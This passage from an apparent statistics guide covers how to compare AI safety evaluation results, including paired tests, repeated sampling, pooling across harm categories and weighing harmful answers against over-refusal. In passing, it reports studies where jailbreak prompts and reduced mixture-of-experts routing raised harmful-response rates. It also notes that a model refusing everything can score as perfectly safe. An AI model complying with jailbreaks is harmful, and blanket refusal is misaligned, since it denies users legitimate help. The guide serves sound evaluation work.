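With the plain arcsine, *PresenceBench* could have reported a significant rise in the failure rate. The count-corrected and pooled tests give p-values almost exactly at 0.05, where classifying the result as significant or not means very little. The interval is more informative, because it runs from no increase to a rise of more than 15 points. The cautious reading seems right, but the data don't show that the layer is harmless either. A real seven-point rise would matter a great deal, and 72 cases per condition are too few to tell whether there is one.

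In the larger comparison, the arcsine difference is 2.64 standard errors from zero and the raw difference is 2.60. All four tests indicate that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With this many failures in both samples, an evaluator can use whichever scale is easier to explain.

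## Comparing models on the same requests and with repeated samples

The standard error of h, √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), assumes that the two models answered separate, independent samples of requests. Most evaluators instead give both models the same requests, and some requests are hard for every model. For example, both models might comply with a harmful request that looks like chemistry homework. A shared failure adds one to each model's count and leaves the gap unchanged, so the gap is usually less noisy than the formula implies.

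When two models answer the same n requests, the variance of h is about 2(1 − r)/n instead of 2/n, where r is the correlation between their failures across requests. With r = 0.5, the variance is half as large. The main convenience of h is that its standard error is known before the test, but that no longer holds here because the evaluator can only find r from the results on individual requests.

### Concordant and discordant requests

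In a paired comparison, a request is concordant if both models pass it or both fail it, and discordant if only one fails. The exact McNemar test uses only the discordant requests. If the models have equal failure rates, each discordant request is equally likely to be either model's failure, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a small example, in which a new method fixes 8 of 20 tasks and breaks 1. The other 11 tasks are concordant, so the test uses only 9. Nine coin tosses split 8 to 1 or more unevenly 3.9% of the time, so p = 0.039.

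Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 harmful requests. The first fails on 20 and the second on 10. The arcsine test for independent samples gives p = 0.06. The result of a paired test depends on how many failures the models share.

| Failures shared | Only the first model fails | Only the second model fails | McNemar p-value | Tango 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 0.10 | −0.08 to 2.18 |
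| 5 | 15 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.14 to 2.02 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.54 to 1.83 |

The first and last rows both have failure rates of 2% and 1%, a raw difference of one point and an h of 0.083. The evidence that the second model is safer is strong in the last row, where that model fails only on requests that the first also fails on, but weak in the first row, where each model fails on requests that the other handles. No change of scale can distinguish the rows, because the two rates don't show which requests each model failed on.

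The Tango interval in the last column is a confidence interval for the paired raw difference. Like the Wilson interval for a single rate, it includes every possible true value that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error recalculated for each possible value.

Pairing can also reduce the number of requests needed. If the first model fails on every request that the second fails on, distinguishing failure rates of 2% and 1% with 80% power takes about 790 shared requests, compared with roughly 2,500 per model in separate samples. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared the two designs on 40 pairs of results from a public leaderboard. The paired design needed fewer questions in all 40 comparisons, by a median factor of 2.15.

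For planning, the evaluator can multiply the usual 15.7/h² by (1 − r), using an r from earlier tests. Kotawala warns against applying the same multiplier to 7.85/h², because that gives about half the requests needed. For rare failures, even the correct formula gives only a first guess. In the example with fully shared failures, r is 0.70 and the formula gives about 670 requests when 790 are needed.

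### SafeStart and the noise between runs

Mixture-of-experts models send each piece of text through a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and operators can speed them up by using fewer experts. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this weakens refusals. For a paired comparison, the researchers gave nine models the same 472 harmful requests with and without the speed-up and counted the requests whose label flipped in each direction. They tested the flips with the exact McNemar test and reported Tango intervals for the changes in percentage points.

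The largest effect in the main tests was on Qwen1.5-MoE, with a jailbreak prompt that told the model not to refuse. Speeding up the model by keeping only three of its four active experts raised the harmful-response rate from 46.6% to 65.0%. The change turned 101 safe responses harmful and 14 harmful responses safe, a split far too uneven to be due to chance.

On the plain requests, the same model's harmful-response rate was 7.6% both before and after the speed-up, so the raw difference and h were zero and the McNemar p-value was 1. But 14 responses had become harmful and 14 had become safe, compared with nine flips in total when the researchers reran the original model. The speed-up had changed which requests the model failed on without changing how many. The McNemar test can't detect this because it only compares the number of flips in each direction, so evaluators should report both counts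 as well as the net change.

A non-significant result doesn't prove that two rates are equal. Potraghloo and colleagues called a change equivalent to zero only if its 90% interval lay within three percentage points of zero. That margin is reasonable for a model that gives harmful help on 25% to 45% of jailbreak requests. For a model that fails on 1% of requests, it could allow the failure rate to more than triple, so tests at low rates need a much narrower margin.

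The researchers also measured how much the results varied between runs of the same model. They ran seven of the original models four more times each, with the requests in a different order, which gave 84 comparisons with the first runs. Up to 12.5% of the labels changed, and the net change reached 2.75 percentage points. Four of the 84 McNemar tests gave p-values below 0.05, about the number expected by chance.

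These models were running at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next word. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) explains why reruns can still differ. The other requests processed at the same time change the order of the arithmetic, which causes tiny rounding differences. One of these can change a word, and the rest of the response then diverges. In that study, 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts flipped between runs, but flips in opposite directions nearly cancelled out.

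A paired test can still mislead if the baseline run was unusual, because it treats the baseline labels as fixed. On another model, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, all four reruns had lower harmful-response rates under the jailbreak than the first run, by 1.5 to 3.6 points. Keeping four of the six active experts appeared to lower the rate by about 0.6 points compared with that first run, but raised it by 1.2 points compared with the average of all five runs.

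Pairing runs by random seed gave consistent results when Potraghloo and colleagues turned on random sampling. The original Qwen1.5-MoE's harmful-response rate was 53.8%, 49.6% and 39.0% under three different seeds. Under the same seeds, a faster version that used fewer experts had rates 17.2, 16.5 and 17.6 percentage points higher. Comparing the original model under the first seed with the faster version under the third would have shown an increase of only 2.8 points.

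### When few requests are discordant

A paired test's power depends on the number of discordant requests, meaning those where the two models' outcomes differ. This number can be small even when the models are tested on many requests. With five or fewer discordant requests, no split between the models is significant, just as no split of five failures is significant in Fisher's exact test.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They gave five models 370 harmful requests in the original English and in four other forms, including a paraphrase, a Chinese translation and a mixture of the two languages. They then ran 20 McNemar tests, one for each combination of model and new form. GPT-4o-mini showed the clearest increase in harmful responses. Translating the requests into Chinese changed 24 of its responses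 from safe to harmful and 2 from harmful to safe, raising its failure rate from 7.6% to 13.5%.

The number of discordant requests ranged from 6 to 64, with a median of 26. With 26 discordant requests, a test at the ordinary 5% threshold has about 80% power only if the true split is around 78 to 22 or more extreme, which is a change of about four percentage points across all 370 requests. Zhou and colleagues used a stricter threshold to allow for running 20 tests, so their power was lower. Only six of the 20 tests passed that threshold, and they rightly attribute this partly to low power.

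Responses to individual requests were less stable than the overall rates. Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13.0% of requests got a safe response in the original wording but a harmful one in at least one other form. To check for noise, the researchers repeated the original wording five times at temperature 0 on two of the models. No safe response became harmful, although 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeats differed in wording. *SafeStart*'s reruns were much noisier, so evaluators should measure this noise on their own systems rather than rely on a figure from another study.

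### Why ten responses are worth less than ten requests

Many evaluators sample several responses to each request, because a model may refuse once and comply the next time. If a test has 500 requests with ten responses each, the 5,000 responses are not independent, since a request that produces one failure is likely to produce another.

The intraclass correlation ρ measures how alike responses to the same request are. It is the share of total variance that comes from differences between requests. If the overall failure rate is p and one response to a request fails, a second response to that request will fail with probability p + ρ(1 − p). With p = 1% and ρ = 0.5, this probability is about 50%.

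Each response has variance p(1 − p), and any two responses to the same request have covariance ρp(1 − p). Averaging the m responses to one request therefore gives

variance = p(1 − p)/m × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, an idea that *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In the example, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 5,000 responses carry about as much information as 909 independent ones.

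| Requests | Responses per request | Design effect, ρ = 0.5 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 3 | 1,667 |
| 500 | 10 | 5.5 | 909 |
| 100 | 50 | 25.5 | 196 |

Each request is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent responses, however many responses the evaluator samples. With ρ = 0.5, 500 requests are equivalent to at most 1,000 independent responses. Measured correlations vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, found a ρ of 0.258, which made 2,400 responses equivalent to about 407 independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 when language models graded the same item ten times, so the ten grades were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

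The arcsine transform doesn't fix this. Its slope cancels p(1 − p) from the variance but leaves the design effect, so the variance of the arcsine value is about 1/909 in the example, not 1/5,000. Suppose two models, with failure rates of 2% and 1%, each answer a separate set of 500 requests ten times. If the evaluator treats the responses as independent, h is 4.2 standard errors from zero. With the design effect included, it is 1.8. The variance may also not be constant, because ρ can differ between models and between failure rates.

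Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the responses to each request and then computing the standard error from those averages. To compare two models on the same requests, the evaluator computes the standard error from the difference between their averages on each request. This accounts for both the pairing and the repeated responses. Widening the error bar by each model's own design effect would be a mistake because, as *Who Gets Named* points out, shared requests make a comparison between models more precise.

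Pairing and averaging work best together. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. With one response per question and no pairing, models that get about half the questions right must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

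Repeated sampling also makes it easy to confuse the share of prompts that lead to harmful responses with the share of responses that are harmful. Kaur describes a safety test of Anthropic's Claude 2 with 328 prompts and five responses per prompt. Anthropic reported four cases in which the model was more harmful than a standard refusal. Four of 328 prompts gives an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. The share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful matters more directly to users, but it can't be worked out from the report. Kaur recommends publishing the number of responses per prompt and either ρ or the effective sample size.

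### How often refusals change between samples

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured this variation on four fairly small models (7 to 12 billion parameters). Each model answered 876 harmful prompts under 20 settings (four temperatures, each with five random seeds). A grader labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label.

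Those figures overstate how often a model switched between refusing and fully complying, because a change from refusal to partial compliance also counted. They also include changes caused by temperature. When temperature was fixed, 9.5% of prompts changed label at temperature 0 and 19.6% at temperature 1.0. Grading added uncertainty too. The abstract reports 91.7% agreement between the two graders, but the main text reports 89.0%, which matches the table of counts.

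Larsen then compared smaller samples with the majority label from all 20 responses. A single response matched it 92.4% of the time and the majority of three matched it 95.0% of the time, so Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt. That is sensible for deciding how a model usually handles a particular prompt. It doesn't mean that a failure rate from single responses is wrong by 7.6 points, because unusual refusals and unusual failures partly cancel. One response per request gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate at the setting tested. An evaluator who can collect 5,000 responses and only wants that average should use 5,000 different requests if possible.

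Repeated sampling is more useful for finding requests on which the model occasionally fails, which matter because a malicious user can keep trying. Lowering the temperature to make the results steadier is a poor substitute. Miller advises against it unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature, because it can alter both the model's behaviour and its average score.

### Resampling whole requests

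A bootstrap can account for repeated responses if it resamples requests instead of individual responses. For the test with 500 requests, the steps are as follows.

1. Draw 500 requests at random with replacement, keeping all ten responses to each. If both models answered the same requests, use the same draw for both.
2. Calculate the raw difference or h from the drawn requests.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results.

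The Python library *evalci* (2026) includes a bootstrap of this kind. The method also works when the repeats are variants of a task. *IBBench-Light* (2026) kept all 12 variants of each base task together and used the same resampled tasks for both models. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) resampled whole harmful behaviours, each of which supplied three matched pairs. Counting all the pairs in one McNemar test would have treated related results as independent. Random-effects models are another option, especially for tests that span several languages or harm categories.

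Resampling needs a reasonable number of requests with failures. If all the failures come from one request out of 500, 37% of the resamples leave it out and have a perfect score. If no request has a failure, the interval has zero width, as with the ordinary bootstrap. The design effect doesn't help either, because ρ can't be estimated when every response is the same.

Repeated responses also make a perfect score more likely. Suppose a model fails half the time on one request in 500 and never on the rest, so its failure rate is 0.1% and ρ is about 0.5. With one response to each of 5,000 independent requests, it would have no failures only 0.7% of the time. With ten responses to each of 500 requests, it would have no failures 37% of the time.

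The safest upper limit in that case comes from counting requests rather than responses. If none of the 500 requests produces a failure in ten responses, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6% for the share of requests that would produce at least one. The failure rate per response can't be higher than that share, so 0.6% is an upper limit for it too, whatever the value of ρ. Treating the 5,000 responses as independent would give a limit of 0.06%, which could be far too low.

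## Combining languages, harm categories and test sets

A developer's overall harmless response rate combines many smaller tests. The rates Anthropic published in September 2026 cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, which makes 112 groups of requests if every area appears in every language. Such groups can differ widely in failure rate and number of requests. To compare two models overall, an evaluator can average the groups' rates, average the transformed rates, or fit a statistical model to the failure counts.

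### How much each group should count

The simplest overall rate is total failures divided by total requests. Each group's influence then depends on how many test requests it contains, which may have little to do with how often users send such requests or how much harm a failure would do. Suppose a model fails on 1% of 5,000 fraud requests and 10% of 500 weapons requests. Its overall failure rate is 1.8%, while the plain average of the two rates is 5.5%. A second model with the same two rates, tested on 500 fraud requests and 5,000 weapons requests, would have an overall rate of 9.2% and look about five times as dangerous.

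The evaluator should therefore choose a weight for each group before the test and use the same weights for every model. If the weights w add up to 1, then

overall rate = sum of w × p

standard error = √(sum of w² × p(1 − p)/n)

where p and n are the failure rate and the number of independent requests in each group. The overall rate still counts failures. If the weights match the mix of requests that users send, it estimates the share of those requests on which the model would fail.

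One overall figure can hide where two models differ. Claude Fable 5.1's API failure rate on harmful requests was 1.67 points higher than Claude Opus 5's, and Anthropic attributes most of that gap to the illegal substances area. If the 16 areas had equal weight, the gap in that area would have to exceed 13 points to account for most of the overall gap. The area gap matters far more than the overall one to someone building a drug-advice service.

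### Averaging transformed rates

Suppose a model fails on 1 of 1,000 requests in one area and 200 of 1,000 in another. Its failure rates of 0.1% and 20% average 10.05%, or 201 failures in 2,000 requests. The arcsine values are 0.063 and 0.927, which average 0.495. Converting this average back to a rate gives sin²(0.495/2), or 6.0%. That rate would mean only 120 failures in 2,000 requests, 81 fewer than the model actually had.

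The loss comes from the bend in the arcsine curve. At low rates, averaging arcsine values is nearly the same as averaging square roots, and

(average of the two square roots)² = average rate − (half the difference between the square roots)²

As long as the rates are below 50%, the arcsine average therefore understates the failures of a model that concentrates them in a few areas, which can reverse a ranking. A second model that failed on 7% of requests in both areas would have 140 failures instead of 201, but it would rank worse because its arcsine average would be 7%, compared with 6.0% for the first model.

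Statisticians who combine medical studies usually weight each estimate by one divided by its variance, so more precise estimates count more. This makes sense when all the studies estimate the same quantity, but harm categories have different failure rates. The table shows what happens to the model with 1 and 200 failures.

| Scale | Equal weights, converted back | Weights based on precision, converted back |
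|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 10.05% | 0.22% |
| Arcsine value | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Log-odds | 1.6% | 19.5% |

On the raw scale, the area with one failure gets 160 times the weight of the other because its variance is smaller. On the log-odds scale the weights are reversed, because log-odds are noisiest when failures are rare. The arcsine scale gives the two areas equal weight, because its variance depends only on the number of requests. This is an advantage over the other two scales, but the combined estimate of 6.0% still isn't the model's failure rate.

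Averaging also makes the arcsine's small bias more important. For a group of 1,000 requests with a 1% failure rate, the bias is about 8% of the standard error. Averaging 112 such groups divides the standard error by 10.6 but leaves the bias unchanged, so the bias is more than 80% of the average's standard error. Part of the bias cancels when the evaluator compares two models with similar rates.

### Logistic regression for grouped counts

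Logistic regression, which Warton and Hui recommend in place of the arcsine, works directly with the number of failures in each group. It treats each count as binomial and describes the log-odds of failure as a sum of effects. For a comparison of two models, the formula could be

log-odds of failure = baseline + effect of the policy area + effect of the language + effect of the model

A group of 20 requests automatically has less influence than a group of 2,000, because results from fewer requests are compatible with a wider range of failure rates. The main purpose of the arcsine transform is to make variances equal, but Warton and Hui point out that it fails to do this when groups have different numbers of requests, unless the analyst adds suitable weights.

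Groups often vary more than the binomial model allows, even after the regression accounts for known effects. This extra variation is called overdispersion. In a safety test, it could arise because requests in one harm category are unusually easy to misread in one language. Warton and Hui check for it by dividing the residual deviance, a measure of how badly the model fits, by its degrees of freedom, roughly the number of groups minus the number of estimated effects. Without overdispersion, the result should be near 1. In their example about fish with empty stomachs, the deviance was 5,005 on 242 degrees of freedom, a ratio of about 21.

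Warton and Hui's remedy is a random effect, which adds a separate amount to each group's log-odds. The model assumes these amounts come from a normal distribution and estimates its spread from the data. When Warton and Hui looked only at fish that feed at night, the effect of a species' position in the food chain had a p-value of 0.061 with the arcsine and 0.022 with the random-effects model, so only the second was below the usual 0.05 threshold. The difference doesn't show which method was right, because nobody knows the true effect.

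Warton and Hui therefore ran simulations in which they knew the answer, based on a study that recorded how many of 12 snails in each lineage drilled into a mussel. In a safety evaluation, each lineage would correspond to a policy area with 12 requests. The simulations compared two groups with 3, 6, 12 or 24 lineages each, using 1,000 data sets for each setting. In the overdispersed versions, the lineages' log-odds had a standard deviation of 0.94. If a typical lineage had a rate of 10%, about two-thirds of the lineages would have rates between 4% and 22%.

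Without overdispersion, all the methods had false-alarm rates fairly close to the intended 5%. With overdispersion, ordinary logistic regression gave too many false alarms, and adding more lineages didn't solve the problem. The random-effects model did much better with 12 lineages per group, with a false-alarm rate of 5.1% to 7.3%, but its rate reached 11% with three lineages per group.

The random-effects model also detected more real differences than the arcsine transform, partly because it produced too many false positives in small samples. After this was corrected, its advantage in power was usually about 5% to 15% in small samples. Ordinary logistic regression often had less power than the arcsine transform with only three lineages per group.

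These results support random effects for moderate failure rates, but the lowest true rate in the simulations was 5%. Evaluators whose models fail on 0.1% of requests should therefore simulate their own design. They should also avoid the Wald test, which divides an estimated effect by its standard error and is the default in most logistic regression software. Warton and Hui found that it gives significant results too rarely near 0% and 100%, and they recommend the likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the model fits with and without the effect.

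### The ANOPA reply

The main reply to Warton and Hui comes from Laurencelle and Cousineau, who developed ANOPA, an R package that analyses proportions on the arcsine scale. *Analysis of proportions using arcsine transform with any experimental design* (Laurencelle and Cousineau, 2023) describes the method, which applies the analysis of variance to Anscombe's count-corrected arcsine values and calculates the error variance from the group sizes instead of estimating it from the data. An evaluator could use it to test whether the gap between two models changes from one language to another.

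The answer depends on the scale, however. A new model that cuts the failure rate from 20% to 10% in one language and from 2% to 1% in another halves the rate in both. But the arcsine differences are 0.284 and 0.083, so ANOPA with a large enough sample would show that the improvement differed between the languages.

*Is the ArcSine transformation so asinine in the end?*, a page in the package's documentation, objects to analysing groups as small as three participants and says that logistic regression produces far too many false positives. In its first example, three of three participants succeed in one group and one of three in the other, and ANOPA gives a p-value of 0.14 after a small-sample correction. The page also counts 14 of the 64 possible results (22%) as at least this uneven.

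That count treats all 64 results as equally likely, which is true only if the success rate is 50%. At a rate of 10%, results this uneven would occur only 4% of the time. But such results are most common at 50%, and that rate is consistent with four successes in six, so the example is weak evidence of a difference, as the page states.

In the second example, all three participants in one group succeed and none of the three in the other group do. ANOPA gives a p-value of 0.023, which the page reports as significant, while Fisher's exact test gives 0.10. ANOPA can therefore give a significant result with three participants per group, although Laurencelle and Cousineau themselves recommend at least 20.

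Neither example matches what Warton and Hui did. Their smallest simulations had three lineages of 12 snails in each group, or 36 snails in total per group, not three participants. They traced the false positives to overdispersion that the model didn't account for and to approximations that need large samples. The page's explanation is that the log-odds transform doesn't stabilise the variance, but logistic regression doesn't transform the measured rates, and the binomial model already allows the variance to change with the rate.

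ANOPA also has the first of these problems, because it calculates error variance from group sizes, which doesn't account for overdispersion. If similarities between requests doubled the true variance, a test at the 5% level using either ANOPA or logistic regression without random effects would give false positives about 17% of the time.

ANOPA's sample-size rule is also a poor fit for safety tests. Laurencelle and Cousineau recommend more participants when the rates are extreme, but they call a true rate of 10% very small. For two models that fail about 1% of the time, their formula gives a total of 75 requests, which would produce an average of only 0.75 failures between the two models, too few for any comparison. They also advise that the largest group should be at most 1.5 times the size of the smallest, a limit that many sets of policy areas would exceed.

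Groups with no failures are a problem for both methods. ANOPA adds 3/8 to every count, so a group with no failures in 20 requests gets the arcsine value for a rate of 1.8%, while a group with none in 1,000 gets the value for 0.04%. Small groups with no failures therefore look less safe than large ones with none. In ordinary logistic regression, an area where neither model failed has an estimated effect of minus infinity and provides no information about the odds ratio between the models. A random effect keeps the estimate finite by pulling it towards the estimates for the other areas.

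The random-effects model is the better choice for dozens of groups of unequal size. Warton and Hui suggest replacing its large-sample tests with resampling or simulation-based methods when there are only a few groups.

### Pooling with the double arcsine

Medical researchers have a similar task when they combine studies of how common a disease is. Many use Freeman and Tukey's double arcsine, which adds the arcsines for x and x + 1 cases. Its value depends on the sample size as well as the rate. For example, zero cases give a value of 0.22 in a sample of 20 and 0.02 in a sample of 2,000. To convert a pooled value back into a rate, the analyst must therefore choose one sample size, even though the studies had different ones. Analysts usually choose the harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal), which small studies can pull down sharply.

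*Seriously misleading results using inverse of Freeman-Tukey double arcsine transformation in meta-analysis* (Schwarzer, Chemaitelly and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of this going badly wrong. It combines five studies of hepatitis C in Nepal, with samples from 29 to more than 200,000 people. The table gives the results of its random-effects analyses, which allow the true rate to differ between studies.

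| Method | Infections per 1,000 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain arcsine | 1.94 | 1.76 to 2.13 |
| Double arcsine | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |
| Transformed log-odds | 4.27 | 1.29 to 14.01 |
| Random-effects model of the counts | 1.95 | 1.78 to 2.14 |

The double arcsine gave an infection rate of exactly zero, with no uncertainty, although the studies had found infections. The pooled value was converted back to a rate using the harmonic mean of the sample sizes, which was only 85. For a sample of that size, the lowest possible double arcsine is 0.108, which corresponds to zero infections. The pooled value was about 0.088, below that minimum, so the software returned zero. Using the geometric mean of the sample sizes instead gave 1.59 infections per 1,000, and the arithmetic mean gave 1.96.

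The log-odds transform also did poorly. Two of the studies each had fewer than 50 people and one infection, and the normal approximation made their intervals much too narrow. The analysis then overestimated how much the true rates differed between studies, which raised the pooled rate. Schwarzer and colleagues recommend modelling the counts and consider the plain arcsine the best of the older methods.

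Jeong (2018), in *Domain of Inverse Double Arcsine Transformation*, proposed a partial repair that sets the rate to 0% or 100% when the pooled value is out of range and uses the simpler inverse of the plain arcsine for large samples. Röver and Friede (2022), in *Double arcsine transform not appropriate for meta-analysis*, argue that no method of converting back can solve the problem, because the transform has already put the studies on different scales.

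In an example from the same hepatitis research, one study found 32 infections in 16,557 people (0.193%) and another found 1 in 676 (0.148%), but the second has the higher double arcsine. In another example, four studies with samples of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 all find a rate of exactly 10%. Averaging their double arcsines, weighted by precision, and converting back with the harmonic mean of the sample sizes (36) gives about 8.9%, with an interval of roughly 8.4% to 9.5%, which excludes the 10% that every study found.

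Röver and Friede still consider the double arcsine suitable for a single proportion, where there is only one sample size. They accept the plain arcsine for combining several proportions, or a model of the counts if the analyst doubts the approximation.

Lin and Xu also prefer to model the counts, but they see one advantage in pooling arcsine values, which is that the variances don't depend on the number of events. This avoids a source of bias in pooled log-odds. The drawback is that random-effects analyses assume the studies' true values follow a normal distribution, which has no limits, while arcsine values have limits that correspond to 0% and 100%.

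Researchers still use the double arcsine for language technology. Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs (2025), in *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models*, combined 195 accuracy figures from 20 studies of programs that classify the sentiment of Twitter posts. They chose the double arcsine because some accuracies were close to 100%, where the variance of the log-odds is unstable, and because the other transforms they tried gave less normal distributions. To explain this choice, they cite Schwarzer and colleagues and Warton and Hui, although each paper warns against a type of arcsine method. The choice probably did little harm because the pooled accuracy was about 80%, far from both 0% and 100%. Using the double arcsine would be much riskier for a pooled failure rate of 0.2%.

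### Hierarchical models and HiBayES

A hierarchical model extends random effects to several levels of grouping. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian version from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its levels are repeated attempts at an item, items within a subdomain, subdomains within a domain, and the language models under test. In a refusal evaluation, the items would be requests, and the domains and subdomains could be policy areas and languages.

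The simplest example in the paper compares one model's performance in two domains. For each domain, it assumes that

number correct ~ Binomial(number of items, p)

log-odds of p ~ Normal(shared centre, spread between domains)

The symbol ~ means "follows the distribution". The software estimates the domain rates, the centre and the spread together. Because the domains share a centre, results in one affect the estimate for another, which statisticians call partial pooling. Estimates for small domains move furthest towards the centre, especially when the domains appear to be similar.

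As a simpler example, suppose results from other policy areas suggest a failure rate of 2%, and the evaluator gives that rate as much weight as 100 requests. The estimate for an area with x failures in n requests is then (x + 2)/(n + 100).

| Failures in the area | Measured rate | Estimate after partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 1.7% |
| 3 of 20 | 15% | 4.2% |
| 30 of 200 | 15% | 10.7% |
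| 300 of 2,000 | 15% | 14.4% |

Partial pooling keeps an evaluator from overinterpreting a perfect score on 20 requests, but it can also hide a real problem. Three failures in 20 requests about biological weapons might mean that the model is unusually dangerous in that area, and a partially pooled estimate of 4.2% would understate that danger. The exact interval for that area alone is wide, from 3% to 38%, so it makes sense to run more requests there.

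The strength of the pull depends partly on the prior. In the two-domain example, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior under which the domains' log-odds usually lie within about 0.1 of the shared centre. Failure rates of 0.1% and 20% differ by 5.5 in log-odds. Thousands of items can outweigh such a prior, but 20 requests per area might not, so a safety evaluator would need a wider prior.

HiBayES reports an average estimate for each quantity and a 95% highest-density interval, the narrowest range that contains 95% of the posterior distribution. Luettgau and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, with 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. Estimated accuracy was 47% for coding (44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Counting every item equally would give an overall score of about 78%, because most items tested reasoning. The overall HiBayES estimate was midway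 between the two domain scores.

That midpoint solves the problem of unequal numbers, but the shared centre is on the log-odds scale, so it has the same fault as an average of transformed rates. For areas with failure rates of 0.1% and 20%, the midpoint in log-odds is 1.6%, not 10.05%. An evaluator who wants a rate that counts failures can still get one from the fitted model:

1. Take a random draw from the posterior distribution, which gives a plausible log-odds of failure for every group and model.
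2. Convert each group's log-odds into a failure rate.
3. Average the rates with the chosen weights, and subtract one model's average from the other's.
4. Repeat this for thousands of draws and report the middle 95% of the differences.

These steps are also safer than the paper's rule for comparing models. Luettgau and colleagues call two models different if their intervals don't overlap, and equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. For two independent estimates with equal standard errors, calling the models different requires a gap of about 2.8 standard errors of the difference instead of the usual 1.96, so the rule misses some real differences.

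Under the second condition, two models can count as equivalent just because one has too little data. With a uniform prior, a model with no failures in 20 requests has an interval of 0% to 13% for its failure rate. A model with 50 failures in 1,000 requests has an interval of about 4% to 6.5%, which lies inside the first. The two models would count as equivalent, although the first might be far safer.

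Hierarchical models can also allow for overdispersion. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* page describes a test of AI agents on GAIA, a set of practical tasks. An agent solved many of these tasks either every time or never. A beta-binomial model, in which the success rate itself varies according to a beta distribution, fitted these results better than a binomial one. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, also found a markedly better fit with a beta-binomial model on a mathematics test and a test of agents. The same pattern would appear if one harmful request always got through a model's defences and many others never did.

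*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with three other methods, including a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. As the amount of data changed, the bootstrap's estimates of the effect of extra reasoning shifted about four times as much as the hierarchical model's. The paper promotes the HiBayES package. It also tests capabilities, so it doesn't show how well hierarchical models work when nearly every group has no failures.

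Before fitting any such model, the evaluator has to decide whether the result should apply only to the requests in the test or also to similar ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls accuracy on the test requests benchmark accuracy and accuracy across the wider set of similar requests generalized accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guide, some pairs of language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In the guide's analysis of 22 language models, random-effects models often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions.

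The same choice applies to policy areas. Anthropic chose its 16 areas deliberately rather than sampling them at random from possible harms. To calculate an interval for the overall rate across those 16, the evaluator needs to account only for the uncertainty within each area. Predicting the failure rate in a seventeenth area would also require accounting for the variation between areas, which would make the interval much wider.

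Modelling the counts can't make up for having too few failures. Lin and Xu warn that with fewer than about ten groups or ten events, the fitting process may not reach a stable answer, and the older methods may then give heavily biased answers. An evaluator with six failures across 112 groups should list the areas and languages where they occurred, and give an exact interval for the total if the requests are independent.

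## Weighing harmful answers against refusals of harmless requests

Combining results across languages and harm categories leaves two failure rates, one for harmful requests and one for harmless requests. Neither rate can rank models alone, because a model can get a perfect score on harmful requests by refusing everything, or on harmless requests by answering everything. If one model does better on harmful requests and another does better on harmless ones, the evaluator has to decide how many refusals of harmless requests are as bad as one harmful answer.

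The choice of weights doesn't affect which model does better when one has lower failure rates on both harmful and harmless requests. On claude.ai, Claude Fable 5.1 had lower failure rates than Claude Opus 5 on both harmful requests (0.47% against 1.46%) and harmless ones (0.34% against 0.47%). On the API, Fable 5.1 gave more harmful answers but refused fewer harmless requests, so the comparison depends on the weights.

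### How the scale sets an exchange rate

Moving from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 on the API lowers the harmless response rate by 1.67 percentage points, which is a loss, and lowers the over-refusal rate by 0.09 points, which is a gain. When the two changes are added together, the choice of scale determines how much the gain offsets the loss.

| Scale | Loss on harmful requests | Gain on harmless requests | Loss divided by gain |
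|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference (points) | 1.67 | 0.09 | 19 |
| h | 0.081 | 0.060 | 1.35 |
| Log-odds gap | 0.39 | infinite | 0 |

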